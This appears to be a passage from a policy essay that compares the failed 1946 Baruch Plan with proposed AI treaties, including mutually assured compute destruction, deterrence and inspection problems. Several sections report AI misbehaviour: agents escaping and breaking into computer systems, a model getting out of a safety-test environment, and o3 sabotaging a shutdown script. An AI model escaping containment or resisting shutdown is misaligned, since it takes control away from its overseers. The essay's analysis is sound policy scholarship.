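The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, published in July 2026, objects that this is only half a deal. Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what companies are doing and how each side could destroy the other's compute, but it hardly explains how the governments would settle a disagreement before resorting to that. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties have to fight about, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure as an example.

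The critic doubts that the missing procedure is an oversight. Any rule that suited Washington would tend to put off Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote, just as the Soviet Union refused to in 1946. The critic also points out that the governments in the scenario make sensible decisions, such as pausing at the right moment, although nothing in a contest of bargaining power makes such decisions likely.

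A member of the AI Futures team replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and thought they had chosen well. He offered to adopt a better form of international governance if somebody proposed a workable one. Even without one, he argued, public research and mutually assured compute destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, with governments improvising case by case.

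His last argument assumes that the governments have already signed. If they have, two presidents who shout at each other over published evidence are probably safer than two who know nothing about each other's projects. But the critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, whereas a deal that lets a rival cripple a country's economy creates a definite danger as soon as it takes effect.

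The World Trade Organization supports the critic's case less than it seems to, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to its appeals body, which could not hear cases from December 2019 onward. A written procedure does not bind a great power that is determined to disable it, but it can still settle the many disputes that neither side would wreck the system to win.

Plan A could include a modest procedure that doesn't give any third country the deciding vote. Each government could have the right, a limited number of times a year, to halt a disputed type of training everywhere for 30 days while experts from both countries examined it. The MIRI draft gives its Director-General a similar power to tighten limits for 30 days. In the continual learning case, the Americans could have stopped the work at once, and the presidents would have had a month to debate it. A government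 could misuse the right to slow down a competitor, but each misuse would leave it with one fewer halt for a real emergency.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to make governments keep their promises. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes one version. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and its chips would keep running only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would go to Canada, according to Friedman. If one country broke the deal, the other could shut down or destroy the violator's compute, but would lose its own.

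Plan A needs such a strong threat because a huge stock of computing power, which Forethought calls dry tinder, would build up while governments held AI back. If the deal collapsed, a country could use it to race to superintelligence much faster than it could today. Forethought argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If a rapid improvement in AI were already 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, making it a hundred times faster could not make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden jump in AI, and the risk of extinction were only 10 per cent, the extra compute could make things much worse. The deal would then be safer than no deal only if the threat of destruction worked.

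Like the balance of plants in 1946, the arrangement is meant to ensure that no country gets far ahead if the agreement breaks down. But Plan A's data centres would stand where the rival could reach them, whereas the Authority's plants would have been on each country's own soil, where that country could seize them.

| | Balance of plants, 1946 | Mutually assured compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
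| **Where the equipment is** | On each power's own territory | Within the rival's reach |
| **Response to a violation** | Seize the plants at home | Shut down or destroy the rival's compute |
| **Cost of responding** | Small | Very large: the rival responds in kind |
| **After a breakdown** | Several countries make bombs | Neither country has much compute |

A breakdown of Plan A would leave the world in better condition than a breakdown of the Baruch Plan, since countries without compute cannot race. But the threat to destroy compute is harder to believe. Under the Baruch Plan, a government that seized the atomic plants on its own territory would have lost almost nothing. Under Plan A, a government that destroyed its rival's compute would lose its own, and much of its economy might depend on that compute by then. It would be unlikely to do this over a small violation.

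Destroying everyone's compute might also hurt one country more than the other. The critic of Plan A imagines that China comes to depend less on AI chips than the United States does. China could then gain an advantage by destroying everyone's compute, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. American leaders who foresaw this would be reluctant to enter the arrangement. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would destroy the compute on impulse.

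Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first, seize them or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some missiles, such as those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack, so neither side has to rush to attack. He is right about false alarms, but his point about striking first depends on the design. A country that lost all its data centres in Mongolia could still stop sending "continue" messages to the chips in Canada, so its rival would gain nothing from the surprise. The designers would have to make sure that this ability to retaliate survived an attack.

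Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Both governments would have to agree to host another country's most valuable equipment, knowing that someone might one day destroy it.

### Deterrence without an agreement

Governments might threaten each other's AI projects without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper compares this with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return.

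The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of this idea. Plan A would require governments to do more beforehand. They would move their data centres and fit their chips with switches to make sure the threat would work. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on sabotage already being relatively easy. Their proposal is much easier to start because it needs no treaty, votes or Chinese signature.

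It also lets each government decide what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance. Washington might see a large Chinese training run as such a bid, while Beijing saw the same run as ordinary commercial competition. The MIRI draft would at least require an attacker to state its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. But sabotage can be more limited than destroying all compute, so a government might be more willing to use it.

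### Why an unclear warning is a weak trigger

Nuclear deterrence depends partly on clear warning of an attack. The critic of Plan A points to the radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada that can detect incoming missiles and bombers. Each side knows that the other would see an attack, and knows that the other knows this. He asks readers to imagine that the only warning of a launch came from a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who had concluded that missiles might be in the air. He thinks a warning of dangerous AI would be more like the panel's than the radar's.

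An example with invented numbers shows how much the false alarm rate matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the rival is secretly racing to superintelligence. The monitors raise an alarm in 90 per cent of the years when it is racing and in 5 per cent of the years when it is not. Over 10,000 years, there would be 90 true alarms in the 100 years of racing and 495 false alarms in the other 9,900, so an alarm would be right about 15 per cent of the time. If false alarms came in only 0.01 per cent of the years when the rival is not racing, as they might with good radar, there would be about one false alarm, and an alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time.

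Suppose a country would lose 100 points if it failed to stop a real race, and that any of the responses below would stop it. A response is worthwhile if the alarm is likely enough to be real.

| Response | Cost to the country that orders it | Worth it if the chance of a real race is above | After an alarm that is right 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Special inspection** | 1 | 1% | Worth it |
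| **One-month halt to the suspect work** | 10 | 10% | Worth it |
| **Destruction of both sides' compute** | 60 | 60% | Not worth it |

If destruction is the only possible response to an alarm, a sensible government will do nothing. Its rival can work this out and race, as long as it keeps the evidence unclear. The government could threaten to strike after any alarm, but then a false alarm could lead it to strike an honest rival. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 is 43 per cent.

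The example favours the mild responses, which might not stop a determined cheat. But an inspection can also turn a 15 per cent suspicion into near certainty, which makes the threat of destruction believable. The missing procedure is therefore a problem for deterrence as well as for diplomacy. Without intermediate steps, the two governments would have to choose between ignoring a warning and wrecking both economies.

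A treaty can make some warnings clearer by banning things that are easy to recognise, which is why the consultants of 1946 wanted to ban national uranium mines. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who breaks its limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

This shows that somebody has broken a rule, but not that others are in danger. A missile launch shows both. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be twice the legal limit, but by 2025 companies had completed larger runs without disaster. Few governments would bomb a data centre over such a run, and a threat to do so would not be very credible. An illegal uranium mine in 1946 would have raised the same doubt, because a mine is a long way from a bomb.

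Plan A would have no fixed limit of this kind, because its ceiling on capabilities would keep rising. It relies instead on openness, which should reduce arguments about the facts. But in the plan's own scenario, the regulators disagree about whether the Chinese company's results on continual learning are dangerous, even though everybody can read them.

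## Whether a better-designed plan would have been accepted

The disputes over inspection, staging and the veto explain why the two governments rejected each other's plans, but they do not show that a better plan would have succeeded. If Stalin would have refused every version, or if Washington would have backed out of any version he accepted, the talks would have failed even if these disputes had been settled. A treaty needs both sides, so it can be no more likely than the less willing side's agreement. If there was a 5 per cent chance that Stalin would accept any form of international control, even the best design had at most a 5 per cent chance of success.

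### Stalin's commitment to a bomb

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan cannot have caused it. The historian David Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, says Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. That gave him reason to attack the American plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable.

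Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put the case more strongly in their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, they argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia, and that he would stop at nothing to get his own. A review of the book in Times Higher Education notes that Henry Stimson and a few others in Washington thought seriously about how to reach an agreement, but there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow".

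Stalin's cables from the autumn of 1946 could suggest more interest than this. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the delegation's "passive defense" made the Soviet Union look opposed to any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Ten days later Molotov proposed that the Soviet position include permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed, specifying that atomic inspection should be permanent, while inspection of general arms cuts could be temporary.

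This went well beyond Gromyko's June draft, which had no article on inspection. But Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing control, and he wanted the new bodies to sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In the cables that Holloway describes, the two men discuss wording and tactics, but not stopping the Soviet programme. Even Skobeltsyn expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

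Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, but he added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." This suggests that Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected from Truman, so the remark is less conclusive evidence that Stalin would have rejected any plan. A bomb programme also does not prove that a government would refuse to disarm. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks.

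It is still hard to imagine an offer that would have changed Stalin's mind. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. If he did not fear an arms race, he had little to gain from ending it, and an agreement would have required him to give up the secrecy he valued most.

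### How much Washington wanted an agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the American side relies heavily on the historian Gregg Herken, whose book *The Winning Weapon* is named after a phrase some Americans used for the bomb. Many officials believed that the monopoly, however brief, gave them diplomatic power. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Herken and another historian, Barton Bernstein, for the point that merely discussing international control could weaken this leverage.

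Officials also relied on the bomb to defend Europe, because the Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, wrote that by January 1947 American demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan "would leave the United States naked" (quoted in Wu). If he was right, Soviet acceptance would by then have alarmed the Americans who were promoting the plan.

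Baruch's team believed that the plan contained the largest concessions the United States could safely make. If Moscow refused, they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades, and they preferred that to a weaker agreement. The historian Shane Maddock mentions a harsher interpretation, in which Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". This probably goes too far for the American effort as a whole. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was written in the belief that it could work, and Truman was attracted to international control in early 1946. By the middle of the year, about when Baruch presented the plan, Truman had become convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy and had lost interest.

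The arsenal that Washington was reluctant to give up was tiny. In January 1946 a committee of military planners assumed that the air forces had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman did not know the number, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. If officials had known the real number, they might have valued the monopoly less, but they might also have been more cautious about inspections and exchanges, which could have shown Moscow how few bombs there were.

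### Congress and the choice of Baruch

In February 1946 the American public learned that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets. Craig and Radchenko argue that after that it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to trust the Soviet Union and give up the American atomic monopoly. The reviewer in Times Higher Education finds this persuasive and calls the resulting plan "preordained to fail".

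Truman named Baruch the following month. According to American Diplomacy's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), another review of the book, Truman chose him to influence public opinion and win over senior Republican senators. Their support mattered because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 33 of the 96 senators at the time could have blocked any agreement.

This limited what a better design could have achieved. A fixed date for American disarmament, or an early halt to bomb production, would have made the plan more attractive to Moscow but harder to get through the Senate. Baruch had won the senators' confidence by promising no disclosures without safeguards, so he could hardly have offered the Soviet Union a visible concession at the start.

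Congress was arguing at the same time about who should control atomic energy at home. A bill from October 1945 had the military's support, and a rival bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December favoured civilian control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel damaged the prospects for international control. Republicans and conservatives sided with the military on domestic control, which led them to side with it on international control too. The scientists who might have improved the American plan were busy lobbying. Bernstein found that in 1946 they gave "far more energy and thought" to civilian control than to analysing plans for international control. They were also divided over the bills, as Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the military-backed one and most of the other atomic scientists opposed it.

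Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act on 26 July 1946, six weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act created a civilian commission and provided that an international agreement on control would override the Act where they conflicted. But it banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu thinks these restrictions may have led other governments to doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly.

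Britain had already discovered how little the Americans would share. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed on full collaboration after the war, but in April 1946 Truman told the British that his own later promise of "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, not help with building plants. The Americans refused partly because they thought a secret agreement would breach the UN Charter and be hard to reconcile with the coming talks on control. Even so, a government that would not help its wartime partner build a reactor was unlikely to take risks for the Soviet Union.

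### Whether Baruch spoiled a better plan

Truman later recalled that Baruch, who had refused to be a "messenger boy", was driven by a need for "public recognition". Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch also changed the plan to reduce the risk to the United States if it failed, and to protect private industry. American Diplomacy raises the possibility that James Byrnes, the Secretary of State and an old friend and fellow South Carolinian, colluded in the changes. Their friendship is weak evidence for this, and Byrnes had taken a more flexible plan to Moscow only a few months earlier.

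Soviet officials denounced Baruch's changes at once, but this does not show that they would have accepted the original plan. Without the punishments that Baruch added, Gromyko would have lacked his best public argument, the defence of the veto.

His other objections would have remained, because Baruch had taken the order of steps from the original report, which went even further than Baruch's plan on international ownership. Wu quotes Joseph Lieberman, a historian of the talks, who wrote that even the consultants thought adopting their plan would cause "no less than another revolution in Russian society". In return, the Soviet Union would have received a share in atomic development, although it knew it could build its own bombs in three or four years.

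The consultants were trying to design a system that would work and said very little to each other about whether Moscow would accept it, which Wu considers a weakness of American policy from the beginning. Baruch probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse and harder for the public to see through the refusal, but there is little reason to think the plan was likely to succeed without him.

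### Europe, Iran and the lack of trust

The American and Soviet governments had been falling out since early 1945 over Poland, Romania and Germany. Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the American programme of wartime aid, may have hardened Soviet attitudes. In early 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Washington also worried about Soviet pressure on Turkey.

Lieberman suggested that the United States might have rescued the atomic talks by recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, because Stalin might then have felt secure enough to admit some inspectors. Wu calls the idea impossible to prove or disprove. It does address Soviet fear of invasion, which no clause about the Authority could do. But Soviet troops already held most of the region, so recognition would have given Stalin little he did not already have, and Truman would have had to defend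 it to a public that had just read about the spies.

Mistrust cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two governments later signed arms agreements without trusting each other much more.

### Why Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than it needed. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. Even if the two governments had signed an agreement, it might soon have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and politics in either country could have changed. They list the circumstances in which control might have succeeded:

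- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic forces, so that an even bargain is easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or are far more afraid of an arms race.
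- The United States halts the Soviet programme with a preventive attack or by threatening one.

None of these is a change to the plan, and the last would not count as acceptance. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The American public did not want another war, and in early 1946 the United States had too few bombs to make such a threat convincing.

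Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement seems right for 1946, mainly because of Stalin. But the disputes over inspection and staging were more than pretexts. Stalin rejected control partly because he refused to let foreigners travel around the Soviet Union, which was also the issue in the inspection dispute. Similarly, American reluctance to disarm first was both a motive and a position on staging. The veto dispute comes closest to a pretext, since settling it would have left both motives in place.

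### How later agreements avoided the three disputes

Equality of forces is the only condition on Zaidi and Dafoe's list that clearly came closer to being met. The agreements that followed can therefore help show whether the balance of power or the plan's design mattered more.

| | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | First strategic arms limits, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
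| **Inspection** | Of projects the agency helps or governments submit; the superpowers need not open their weapons plants | Compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons | By satellite and other means from outside the country |
| **Order of steps** | Nobody gives up weapons | Countries without bombs renounce them now; the others promise to negotiate disarmament, with no date | Both sides accept limits at the same time |
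| **Decisions and punishment** | The agency's board votes without a veto, but can only refer serious violations to the Security Council | No penalties of its own | A joint commission discusses complaints; either side can withdraw |
| **Balance of forces** | The US is far ahead | Each can devastate the other | Rough parity |

Nuclear parity does not easily explain why the superpowers accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency, since in 1957 the United States had several thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union several hundred. The Soviet Union had at first refused to discuss an agency without a promise not to use such weapons, much as Gromyko had insisted on prohibition first. It later dropped this demand, which it could do because the agency took nothing important from either superpower. The agency's design was better than the Baruch Plan's mainly in that it attempted much less.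 *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post, describes the agency's work as a series of "partial measures".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty orders its steps much as the Baruch Plan did. Countries without the bomb give up the right to build one and admit inspectors, while those that already have it disarm later. The Soviet Union found this unacceptable in 1946, but by 1968 it was one of the countries that could keep their bombs, and the remaining unfairness fell on others. China and France, which had bombs but disliked the treaty, did not join until 1992.

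In a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. As Hatz (2025) summarises their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

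Their argument fits 1972 even better than 1968. The 1972 agreements limited missile defences and put a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States more warheads, so each could accept a freeze without falling clearly behind. Wu, writing as the agreements were signed, thought it almost an axiom that Moscow would not negotiate from a weaker military position. In 1971 the Russia specialist Marshall Shulman told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union had perhaps delayed the talks until its new weapons were in place.

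Vulnerability was not enough by itself, however. By the early 1960s the two countries could do each other terrible damage, yet they still could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they were close to banning all nuclear tests, but Moscow would allow only three inspections a year on its territory and Washington wanted seven. They instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, because each side could detect those without inspectors on the other's territory. The governments and the balance of forces were the same in both cases, so the comparison is about as close as this history comes to an experiment on whether a plan's design affects its acceptance.

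The missile agreements depended on design in the same way. Parity gave both governments a reason to make a deal, but they also needed limits they could check. They had satellites, which nobody had in 1946, and these could see launchers but not warheads. The agreements therefore limited launchers, and both governments went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed.

Neither kind of deal was available in 1946. If the two governments had frozen their arsenals that January, the United States would have kept about seven bombs and the Soviet Union none. A ban on new tests would have let the Americans keep a proven weapon while preventing the Soviets from testing one. Any partial measure would have preserved the American monopoly, so only complete disarmament could have treated the two sides equally, and that required the most inspection and the most trust. Craig and Radchenko make the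 related argument that both governments thought cooperation on the bomb had to be total to protect anyone.

Parity does not make an agreement last, either. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, argues that nuclear cooperation has collapsed in recent years, partly because China now competes with the United States and Russia. The institute thinks cooperation would still benefit all three countries.

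### The limits of a single case

The collapse of the Baruch Plan is a single event, and it can't show whether no design could have worked or whether a good design was necessary but could have worked only after Stalin's death. Distinguishing between these views would require rerunning 1946 with a better plan or a different Soviet leader. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work on the atomic bomb Hatz includes in her review, makes the general point that there are no direct counterfactuals in history.

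The later agreements are weaker evidence than independent cases would be, because mostly the same governments negotiated them after watching the first attempt fail. By 1972 the Soviet Union also had nuclear parity, both sides had satellites, Stalin was long dead, and the two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. These cases can't show how much each change contributed to the agreements.

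Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have led to a different outcome in 1946. They recommend focusing less on the result than on particular moments in the talks, which show how officials formed their beliefs and responded to information. Groves's influence over Truman, for example, shows how secrecy can distort a president's estimate of a rival, whether or not a better estimate would have produced a treaty.

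Even these moments are clearer on the American side, because historians have had much less Soviet material. The Stalin cables that Holloway describes come mostly from the last three months of 1946, when the talks were already failing. Gromyko's remark about what Stalin would have done came forty years later, and Gromyko had himself delivered the refusals. Nobody has found a record of Stalin considering an offer he believed the Americans would honour, and it is quite possible that he never thought he had received one.

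## Where the comparison between atomic energy and AI breaks down

The history of 1946 is a poor guide to AI if AI differs from atomic energy in the ways that mattered most to the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe listed differences between the two in their 2021 study, and most of the list still holds. But they mostly left open whether each difference makes international control easier or harder, and part of what they wrote about secrecy and the role of governments is now out of date. The table covers nine differences, some from their list and some that have become more important since.

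| Difference from atomic energy in 1946 | Effect on international control | Dispute it touches most |
|---|---|---|
| **Private companies own the technology** | Harder to give up, a little easier to inspect | Staging, inspection |
| **AI is already in wide commercial use** | Harder | Inspection, staging |
| **Anyone can download capable models** | Harder | Staging |
| **No disaster like Hiroshima has happened** | Probably harder to start talks | None directly |
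| **Experts disagree about the risk** | Harder | Veto and punishment |
| **Military value has no obvious plateau** | Much as in 1946, but harder than in 1972 | Staging |
| **The US and China trade and know each other well** | Easier | Inspection, punishment |
| **Progress takes months** | Harder | Staging, decisions |
| **AI may endanger its own builder** | Easier, if governments believe it | Inspection, staging |

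### Private ownership and secrecy

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them. If Truman and the Senate had agreed to hand them over, no company could have refused. AI, by contrast, belongs mostly to companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that a Stanford index tracked in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025). In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI.

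Chesterman thinks international organisations are badly suited to this situation, because states built them for states and often oppose letting companies take part. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages" the private sector to obey the law.

Private ownership of AI makes it harder to carry out a treaty in stages. A government that halts training deprives its companies of income, and they can lobby against the treaty before it is signed and for withdrawal afterwards. But private ownership makes inspection a little easier, because a foreign auditor in a commercial data centre sees fewer military secrets than one in a weapons plant.

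Zaidi and Dafoe expected companies to push AI forward "irrespective of what governments do". This was reasonable in 2021 but is now too strong, because the American and Chinese governments can already restrict the technology, even though neither owns it as the United States owned the bomb. The US government decides which foreign customers may buy or rent the best American chips. In May 2026 China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

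Their description of AI as more international and public than atomic technology also needs correcting, because the most capable models are now more secret than they were in 2021. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. It gave a chosen group of defenders access first (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). With more kept secret, inspections would risk exposing more.

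Secrecy may not protect a lead in AI for long. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, and that rival AI teams would stay close behind.

### Wide commercial use

Nobody sold atomic electricity in 1946, and outside mining the Atomic Development Authority would have taken over an industry that hardly existed, so few people would have lost money. Businesses and households already depend on AI, and they would lose something from the first day of a strict treaty. The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A both try to limit this loss by letting people go on using AI, but their inspectors would still have to work in data centres that handle other people's business.

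The commercial use of AI also weakens one incentive for states to join an international agency. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Carl Robichaud of the non-profit Longview Philanthropy said that most states value the International Atomic Energy Agency because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power stations. He was not sure an AI agency could offer anything similar, since the market might spread the benefits of AI without one.

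He may have been too doubtful about poorer countries. Chesterman points out that many of them worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. A UN advisory body found that seven rich countries belonged to all the prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Companies do not build large data centres in most of these countries, so an offer of computing power could still attract them.

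### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished product, whereas making a bomb always took more than knowledge. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who want to control chips much as governments control uranium, found no direct nuclear parallel to publishing weights and thought it could undermine controls on hardware.

In 2023 the defence analyst Paul Scharre thought controlling access to models was becoming more feasible because the leading companies had stopped releasing theirs openly. Chinese companies have since released capable models openly, and the best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

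The difference mainly affects how a treaty can be staged. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a government can dismantle a bomb. A treaty that came into force after a dangerous model was released could only try to limit the hardware people run it on, which inspectors would find much harder than monitoring a few huge training runs.

Governments may also disagree about whether such releases do harm. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped and broke into computer systems. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model after finding more restricted American models less useful. A month later another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, bypassed the closed environment in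 which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Open releases have therefore both helped defenders and spread a model that can evade controls. A ban on them would hurt China more than the United States, and the Chinese government would probably want something in return for agreeing to one.

### No Hiroshima

The delegates of 1946 knew what atomic bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The catastrophic risks of AI were still theoretical when CyberScoop looked at AI treaties in 2023. Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, accepted that major treaties tend to follow disasters but asked, "Do we have to wait? Can we not skip that step?"

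In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, roughly four of which were successfully breached. Together with the escaped agents of July 2026, this shows that the concern about AI is no longer only theoretical, though neither case comes close to the destruction of a city.

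Waiting for clearer evidence makes a technology harder to control. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become expensive and difficult.

It is less clear that a disaster would help. Hiroshima made the public take international control seriously, but it also showed Stalin how powerful the bomb was and led him to speed up his own programme. The effect of an AI disaster would probably depend a great deal on what kind it was. An accident that harmed the country responsible might persuade governments to negotiate, whereas a successful AI attack by one state on another would be more likely to start a race.

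### Disagreement among experts

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems would escape control. Scientists in 1946 had no such dispute about what the bomb would do, though they disagreed about when other countries would get it.

Evidence does not always settle the matter, because experts can draw different conclusions that fit the same results. Dodge and Hochberg cite a May 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. One expert may conclude that the model resists being switched off, even against instructions. Another may conclude that a single sentence removes most of the problem, and that the test was artificial anyway.

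This difference matters mainly for the veto and punishment. If the Security Council had met over an illegal Soviet bomb, its members would have argued about what to do, but they would have agreed that the bomb was dangerous. The two members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council might not even agree that an AI system was dangerous. A fixed limit on training avoids some of these arguments, but also bans some harmless work.

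### No obvious plateau

A country that can destroy its enemy's cities even after a surprise attack gains little from more bombs. If 100 surviving bombs would be enough, a country with 200 left is almost as secure as one with 1,000. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar point in AI at which further advances add little security. Dodge and Hochberg likewise think the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. If they are right, a country that agrees to remain second in AI remains vulnerable.

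The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security if they had no military substitute for it. The 1972 limits on missile defences are consistent with this, because both sides could rely on offensive missiles instead.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were both far below the plateau, the point beyond which extra bombs add little, so each extra bomb mattered a lot. AI lacks a plateau, so it resembles the bomb of 1946 in this respect. But AI may never reach the conditions that let the superpowers agree to limit their missiles in 1972.

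### Trade and mutual knowledge

The great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and their economic systems were incompatible. Truman and Stalin met only once, in 1945, while Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to recommend easing tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way, through a new Board of Trade, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

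AI inspections in China should be easier than atomic inspections would have been in Stalin's Soviet Union, because they would reveal much less that outsiders don't already know. Satellites already watch the largest Chinese data centres, and American researchers can download Chinese models and test them.

Trade also lets governments punish each other mildly. A government can raise a tariff within days and lower it once the other side complies. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so in 1946 they had few penalties stronger than a protest but short of war. However, sanctions hurt both sides, and China can impose them too.

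Trade is also how restricted chips get past export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Relations between the great powers also look worse now than they did to Zaidi and Dafoe in 2021. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the November summit was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

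### Progress in months

The UN Atomic Energy Commission took six months to reach its first vote and almost two years to admit an impasse. At the rate of progress assumed in the MIRI draft, the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of nine during two years of talks. Negotiators who began with a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to lower it to about 10²³ to exclude models of the same ability.

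Long stages would have the same problem. If inspectors took a year to confirm that one stage was complete, the limits for the next would already be out of date. A year is also about four times as long as the recent lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones. A treaty on AI would need someone with the power to change its limits quickly, so who decides matters more than it did in 1946.

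### Whether AI arms control is a category error

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, make the more basic objection that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error". Arms control works by counting things such as missiles and capping their number. But the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write phishing emails and help design proteins, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no difference between these uses. They argue that states really compete over computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings".

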